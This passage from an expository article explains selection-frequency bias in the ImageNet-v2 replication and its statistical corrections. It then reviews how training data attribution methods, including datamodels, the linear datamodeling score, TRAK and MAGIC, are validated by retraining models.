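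The annotation noise $p(\hat{s}|s)$ is the same for both sources, but the distribution of true frequencies $p_i(s)$ differs, so the same observed frequency $\hat{s}$ implies a different true frequency $s$ for each source.

The paper's simple model uses beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. True frequencies follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ in the candidate pool and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$ in ImageNet. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the average true frequency is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in ImageNet. An image selected by seven of ten annotators then has an expected true frequency of 10/15, or 0.67, if it comes from ImageNet, but 9/14, or 0.64, if it comes from the pool.

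The effect on the whole dataset follows in three steps:

1. To match the readings, the builder accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to how common its reading is in ImageNet divided by how common it is in the pool. In this model, that ratio is proportional to $k + \alpha$ for an image that $k$ of $n$ annotators selected.
2. An image with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ selections on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to $ns + \alpha$. With perfect readings it would be proportional to $s$. The extra $\alpha$ lets in too many images with low true frequencies.
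3. Multiplying the pool's distribution by $ns + \alpha$ and rescaling gives the distribution in the new dataset:

$$p_{\text{v2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and $n = 10$, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 71% of the result follows the ImageNet distribution and 29% follows the candidate pool. The average true frequency is 0.57, although the readings used for matching average 0.6. Using forty annotators would raise ImageNet's share to 91%, but no finite number of annotators would raise it to 100%.

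### New annotations and a check on the old ones

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this had happened to the real dataset by collecting new annotations for all of ImageNet-v2 and part of ImageNet, with 40 annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. In the original study, ImageNet-v2 had the higher average, at 73% compared with 71% for ImageNet.

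Both averages were much higher than before, which suggests that the two annotation projects were not equivalent. The 2020 team paid more, accepted only workers with good records and put more ImageNet images in each grid. The workers didn't know which dataset an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets similarly. Still, the team also looked for the bias in the 2019 annotations, where no such differences arise:

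- **Fewer annotators.** Reweighting the candidate pool to match ImageNet left an accuracy gap of about 12 points with ten annotators per image and 14 with five. Noisier readings should produce exactly this pattern.
- **Held-out annotators.** The team used five annotations per image to choose a new dataset and kept the rest to measure it. In one run, the chosen images averaged 71% on the annotations that had selected them and 69% on the others.
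- **A better pool.** The team removed candidates that fewer than two of four held-out annotators had selected, then repeated the matching. The readings in the resulting dataset barely changed, but accuracy rose by about three points.

These checks show that the original data contained the bias, but not how much it affected accuracy. Ten annotations per image are too few to estimate that effect, so the size of the correction depends on the new annotations.

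### From 11.7 points to 3.6

Engstrom and colleagues split the accuracy gap into three parts:

$$A_{S_1} - A_{S_2} = \underbrace{(A_{S_1} - A_{D_2|s_1})}_{\text{bias-corrected gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D_2|s_1} - A_{D_2})}_{\text{selection gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D_2} - A_{S_2})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the old and new test sets, and $D_2$ is the distribution the new images came from. $D_2|s_1$ is $D_2$ reweighted to match ImageNet's true selection frequencies. The team treated the sampling error as negligible.

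Suppose a model labels 80% of easily recognised images correctly and 50% of the others. If the new set contains equal numbers of each, the model scores 65%. If 80% of ImageNet's images are easily recognised, reweighting the new set to match raises the model's score to 74%. If the model actually scores 77% on ImageNet, the 12-point gap consists of a nine-point selection gap and three points that selection frequency doesn't explain.

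Nobody can observe true selection frequencies, so the team estimated the reweighted accuracy in three ways. Before any correction, models scored an average of 11.7 points lower on the re-created test set than on the original.

**Direct reweighting** treats the readings from 40 annotators as the true frequencies and reduces the gap to 5.7 points. The readings are still noisy, so the method has a milder form of the bias it is meant to correct. The gap would be 7.3 points with only ten of the new annotators and 8.5 with five.

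The jackknife, a standard statistical tool, estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one annotation at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes. It assumes the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of annotators. With 40 annotators, the remaining bias is then the average change times 39. Correcting for it reduces the gap to 4.6 points. The real bias seems to shrink slightly differently, so the team thinks this correction is too small.

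**The parametric model** describes the true frequencies directly. It assumes that they follow a mixture of three beta distributions in each dataset, that annotators decide independently with the same probability $s$ of selecting a given image, and that a model's accuracy varies smoothly with $s$. The team fitted these curves to the readings and computed

$$A_{D_2|s_1} = \int_0^1 \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s)\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\, ds.$$

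The gap that remains is 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the original 11.7.

The simplest method alone removes 6.0 of those 8.1 points. So a reader who distrusts the beta distributions can still accept that about half of the drop comes from selection frequency, as long as the new annotations are sound.

The paper lists several sources of error in the final figure. The statistical model does not account for some annotators selecting more images than others regardless of what the images show. Annotators' criteria may also have changed over the years. ImageNet's images met the original annotators' criteria and then served as the standard for the later criteria, while the new images only had to meet the later criteria. Correcting for either problem would probably shrink the gap further. A wrong choice of curves could make the estimate too high or too low, although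 changing the number of beta distributions or annotators made little difference.

### What the correction means for overfitting

The correction also lowers the slope of the line that relates accuracy on the old test set to accuracy on the new one, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 in the 2020 team's collection of models. A ten-point gain on ImageNet then corresponds to a gain of 10.1 points on ImageNet-v2 (plausibly 9.2 to 11.0), down from 11.3 before the correction.

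This weakens one argument against overfitting. Overfitting should push the slope below one, so a slope clearly above one counted against it, but the biased selection may have caused that excess. A slope near one still means that gains on the old test set carry over almost in full, so the correction does not show that overfitting occurred. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, other differences between the images, or both. Recht and colleagues had pointed out that overfitting might lower every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

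Recht seems to have stayed confident in held-out test sets. According to *train test split* (2025), he wrote a blog post in 2023 about how surprisingly effective they are for comparing models. But some evidence suggests that ImageNet's labels are becoming less useful for such comparisons. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) re-scored models using new labels that allow several correct answers per image. The old scores predicted the new ones well for the weaker half of the models, but less well for the stronger half. That could be because models overfit to quirks of the old labels, or because the best models had reached the limit of what those labels can measure.

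### Are the images harder for people too?

Several members of the ImageNet-v2 team continued to treat the drop as a weakness in the models. Their best evidence is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). Five of the researchers trained themselves on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set. Any valid label counted as correct. Each person's two scores differed by less than one point, while models scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNet-v2. ResNet-50, a common model, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%.

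The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) casts doubt on whether "human accuracy" on ImageNet is well defined. That matters less here, because the comparison is between each person's own scores on the two test sets. The result is good evidence that a classifier can do equally well on both sets, and that the drop therefore reflects something about current models.

The five labellers' results don't show that the two sets match in selection frequency. The labellers had 100 example images per class, a written guide and as much time as they wanted, so they could recognise objects that a crowd worker scanning a grid of 48 images would miss. The new images may even have been a little harder, since the median labelling time was a minute or less for 756 of the ImageNet images but only 714 of the new ones. The paper also doesn't specify which version of ImageNet-v2 the new images came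 from, and models score much higher on some versions than on others.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite the human results as a reason to expect a robust model to score equally on both test sets. They tested 204 models and measured how much each one's accuracy on new data exceeded the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. Few models did better than predicted on ImageNet-v2, and the most effective training on extra data reduced one model's drop only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The selection bias probably has little effect on the comparison between models, since they are all tested on the same images. It has more effect on the size of the drop, which would be smaller on a properly matched set.

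Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They count more than one valid label in about 48% of ImageNet-v2 images, compared with 16% in ImageNet. If a picture shows a laptop on a desk but is labelled only "laptop", a model that answers "desk" gets no credit, so such images lower its score. Across 315 models, scores fell by roughly 6 to 14 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-v2 under ordinary scoring. When any valid label counted, they fell by 0 to 11 points, and by less than one point for 78 of the models.

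The main weakness of this explanation is that different annotation projects labelled the two sets, and more generous annotators accept more labels as valid. Anzaku and colleagues report that when Shankar's team labelled samples of both sets, the shares were 34.4% and 30.0%, a far smaller difference. Some of the drop also remained when they compared images with the same number of labels. Cluttered images may also get lower selection frequencies. If so, this explanation overlaps with the 2020 one, and the two corrections can't be added together.

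### The same problem with other tests

Recht and colleagues suggested similar replications for language tasks, which would have the same matching problem. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model has memorised a mathematics test. They write new problems and keep those that five human testers solve about as often as the old ones. If the new problems are harder on average, some of the ones they keep will be hard problems that the testers happened to solve. Models will then score lower on the new test even if they never saw the old one. If the new problems are easier on average, the bias will raise scores instead and could hide real memorisation.

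More testers would reduce the bias. The researchers could detect it by giving both sets of problems to a second group of testers who had no part in the selection, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with held-out annotators.

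## Testing claims about training data by retraining models

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and a data attribution method lists the ten training images most responsible. The classifier might well give the same label without these ten, even if they all show similar dogs and the list looks convincing, because the training set may contain hundreds of such dogs.

A claim that certain training examples caused a model's prediction means that the prediction would have been different without them. Researchers can check this by removing the examples and training the model again. If the prediction doesn't change, the claim was wrong, even if the examples seemed like plausible causes.

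Other tests are easier to run but weaker. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) called inspection by eye subjective and unreliable. They also considered judging a method by how well it performs a useful task, such as finding mislabelled examples, but thought the results would depend too much on the task's details.

### Datamodels

Retraining once tests one claim about one set of examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, tried to predict the outcome for any subset of the training data. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they did the following:

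1. Choose a random half of the training images and train a classifier on them.
2. For each test image, record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the classifier is right.
3. Repeat until there are 300,000 classifiers, each trained on a different random half.
4. For each test image, fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of training images present.

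This function is the datamodel:

$$g_\theta(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i.$$

Each training image $i$ has a weight $\theta_i$, and the prediction for a subset $S'$ is the sum of its images' weights plus a constant. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Training one classifier took 17 seconds on a single GPU, and the same classifiers were used for every test image.

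The team then tested the datamodels on new random halves. They trained 100 classifiers on each half and averaged the margins, and the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with these averages. The relationship also held for the individual images that the team plotted. This is a harder test, because pooling many images can raise the correlation if some images are easier to classify than others. Testing on new subsets mattered because datamodels fitted to all 300,000 classifiers without the penalty predicted the new margins less accurately than datamodels fitted to only 10,000 with it.

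Next, the team used the datamodels to find small sets of training images on which a prediction depends. They removed the images with the largest weights for a given test image, retrained, and checked whether the new classifiers got the test image wrong on average. They report that for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the training set) is enough to flip the prediction. In their detailed results, from 300 sampled test images, the number is 250 or fewer. Retraining confirmed that the chosen set was large enough for over 90% of the sample. As with a successful adversarial attack, this gives only an upper bound, because a smaller set might also work.

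The training images with the largest weights usually resembled the test image, so resemblance is a reasonable clue to influence. Comparing each test image with its ten highest-weighted training images also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. For about 10% of the test images, most of the crowd workers who made the comparison judged that a training image came from the same scene.

The datamodels were fitted to random halves of the training set, so predicting the effect of removing chosen images is a harder test than predicting results for new random halves. The team removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, picked in five ways, and the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. They still warned against expecting accurate predictions for every subset, because they might not have trained enough classifiers to find the best weights and the true relationship might not be linear.

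The size of the random subsets matters too. If hundreds of training images show planes against blue skies, a random half always contains plenty of them, so no single image seems to matter. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which reveals its combined effect. But they are worse at isolating the few images that an unusual test image depends on.

### The linear datamodeling score

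Park and colleagues, a group that included Ilyas but not Engstrom, turned this kind of test into a standard measure for any attribution method. They named it the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test example, it works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example, such as its loss.
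3. Predict each output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in that subset.
4. Rank the actual outputs from lowest to highest, rank the predicted ones in the same way, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

The method's overall score is the average over many test examples. A score of 1 means that the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 is what guessing would achieve. When no values are tied, the rank correlation is

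$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the actual and predicted rank of model $j$.

Suppose five retrained models have losses of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and a method predicts 0.41, 0.44, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.65. The method ranks the first three models correctly but swaps the last two, so two ranks are off by 1 and the LDS is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. If every prediction were ten times as large, the ranks and the LDS would be the same, so a high LDS doesn't show that a method predicts the size of an effect.

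Datamodels do well on the LDS but can require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside the LDS, requires only a handful. It approximates the network with a simpler model for which statisticians already have a good attribution formula. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, it could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Checking a method still takes a lot of computation, since Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500 retrained models to estimate the LDS.

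### Predicting what one model would have done

In *Data Attribution at Scale*, a 2024 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ilyas and colleagues described the underlying problem as "weighted refitting". Each training example has a weight that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to one, and setting a weight to zero removes the example. The task is to predict how the model's output changes with the weights. Classical statistical methods do this well for simple models such as linear regression but poorly for large neural networks.

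Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, begin by splitting the prediction error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{training randomness}}.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $f(w)$ is the output of a model trained with them, and $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction. The first part measures how far the prediction is from the average output over many training runs. The second part, which no attribution method can reduce, measures how much individual runs vary around that average because each starts from different random parameters and uses the data in a different order.

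Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by instead trying to predict how one specific model would have turned out with different data, which they call single-model attribution. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data weights always produce the same model.

Their prediction uses the influence function, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, taken where all the weights equal one:

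$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})^\top (w - \mathbf{1}).$$

Suppose the loss on a test example is 0.50, and its derivatives with respect to the weights of two training examples are 0.02 and 0.03. Removing both examples lowers each weight from one to zero, so the predicted loss is 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.45.

Earlier methods for neural networks only approximated these derivatives. MAGIC computes them exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, using an algorithm called REPLAY that Engstrom, Ilyas and others had developed. It works backwards:

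1. Train the model, saving its state at intervals.
2. Calculate how the loss on the test example would respond to a small change in the final parameters.
3. Go back one training step. Calculate how the weight of each example used in that step affected the result, and add this to the example's score.
4. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in the parameters before that step, then repeat from step 3 until the start of training.

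REPLAY computes a metagradient, which is the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. When REPLAY needs a training state that it did not save, it reruns training from the last saved one.

With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached 0.25. In an experiment that fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in value to the actual losses, which the LDS does not measure. The existing methods' predictions were so far off that they had to be rescaled to fit on the same plots.

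### Larger removals and longer training runs

The influence function describes the effect of small changes in the weights of training examples, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). The exact method's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed, but on a language model fine-tuned on short stories it stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

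MAGIC also needs training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the weights must not change the derivatives much. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom say that modified versions often are, though finding one can take work. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

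Long training runs can cause a more serious failure. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that they had trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the derivatives grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivatives kept the scores finite, but retraining showed that they were unreliable. With twelve retrained models per run, the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in the other, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance.

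The method worked much better over short stretches of training. On a larger model, the LDS was at least 0.99 in three of four 100-step windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar pattern in related methods that trace training step by step. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after an example was used. On a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing examples rose from 0.21 to 0.79 when the learning rate was cut a hundredfold.

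The computation MAGIC needs also limits its use. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further output needs another backward run. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, this is less computation than TRAK needs, but 500 images would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of backward runs by combining several test examples in each one and then estimating their separate scores. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 backward runs gave an LDS of 0.34 and 100 gave 0.45, about half the 0.91 from all 500 runs.

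### One run or the average?

The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is partly due to the rival methods being designed to predict the average outcome of training, while Ilyas and Engstrom scored them on one fixed run. A method could predict the average perfectly and still miss effects specific to that run.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much this kind of variation can lower a score. If $\rho$ is a method's correlation with the true average outputs, its expected correlation with averages over $R$ runs per subset is

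$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for CIFAR-10. Even a perfect predictor of the average would then score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. These figures don't transfer directly to the MAGIC experiment, which used the same random choices for every subset and removed less data. But they suggest that 0.25 understates how well the rivals do at their own task.

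Vary and colleagues propose estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an LDS on CIFAR-10 as 96 subsets did without it.

Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that the two tasks differ. They argue that theirs is harder, because averaging perfect single-model predictions over many random seeds would give a perfect prediction of the average. The reverse is not true. The argument is sound, but they did not test it experimentally, and each extra seed requires more computation.

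Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a particular answer wants to know about that model, but a developer choosing data for the next model needs results that carry over to a new run. Single-run scores may not. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old ones (−0.01 to 0.09), though patterns across whole types of data did repeat. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data that seems unimportant in one run may matter in the next.

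Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs, not just the average. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

### Random removals and chosen ones

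Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC only on random removals. People who use attribution usually want to know about a chosen set, such as every copy of a private document or every example from one source. Results on random removals may be weak evidence of how well MAGIC works in these cases.

Suppose two near-identical training images are each enough to keep a test image correctly labelled. Removing either one changes nothing, so a method may score both near zero and predict that removing both would also change nothing. Retraining without the pair would show that this is wrong, but a random 1% removal includes both images only about once in 10,000 times, so a test with 300 random subsets has about a 3% chance of including such a case. Removing a random half of the training set leaves out both images about a quarter of the time. An LDS measured on half-size subsets therefore tests something different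 from one measured with 1% removed, and the two scores are not directly comparable.

The score's additive form also contributes to the problem. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two predictors can give every example the same individual score and still differ in how they combine examples. The LDS uses only the sum of the scores, so it can't distinguish between such predictors.

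The evidence on chosen removals is mixed. *LoRIF* (2026) removed the highest- or lowest-ranked 1%, 10% or 25% of a language model's training data. Of two attribution methods, the one with the higher LDS also did slightly better on these tests. This supports using the LDS to rank methods, but not to judge how accurately they predict the effect of a chosen removal.

Lee and colleagues found a case where individual scores poorly predicted the effect of a whole group. Worked arithmetic examples included many of the most helpful and most harmful blocks of text, and their average score was near zero. When the team retrained the model without any worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The retraining lasted much longer than the window in which they had computed the scores, and the worked examples had the same format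 as the test. Still, anyone adding up the scores would probably have expected a much smaller effect.

For some models, even the random test takes too much compute. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) estimates that training one barely adequate text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, so 64 retrainings would take more than 500. It instead checks whether the highest-ranked training images contain the concept in question. This takes far less compute, but it doesn't test how the model would change if it were trained without those images.

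### Choosing data by its predicted effect

Engstrom has also used attribution to choose training data. *DsDm* (2024), which he co-wrote, treats selection as an optimization problem. The goal is to find the subset of a pool of candidate data that gives the best performance on target tasks when used with a given training algorithm. Developers often select text that people would consider high quality instead. Training a model on every possible subset would be impossible, so *DsDm* uses datamodels to estimate how the choice of subset affects performance.

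The test here is to train a language model on the selected data and measure its performance. The selected data reliably improved results on the target tasks, and also improved results on new tasks that resembled them. More recently, *GUILD* (2026) used MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy demonstrated behaviour.

Better performance shows that a selection was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the predicted effects were accurate. Predictions that are wrong for most individual examples could still lead to a better set than competing methods produce, as long as they are right about the broad differences. To test the predictions, researchers would also have to train on sets predicted to do badly and compare the predicted results with the actual ones.
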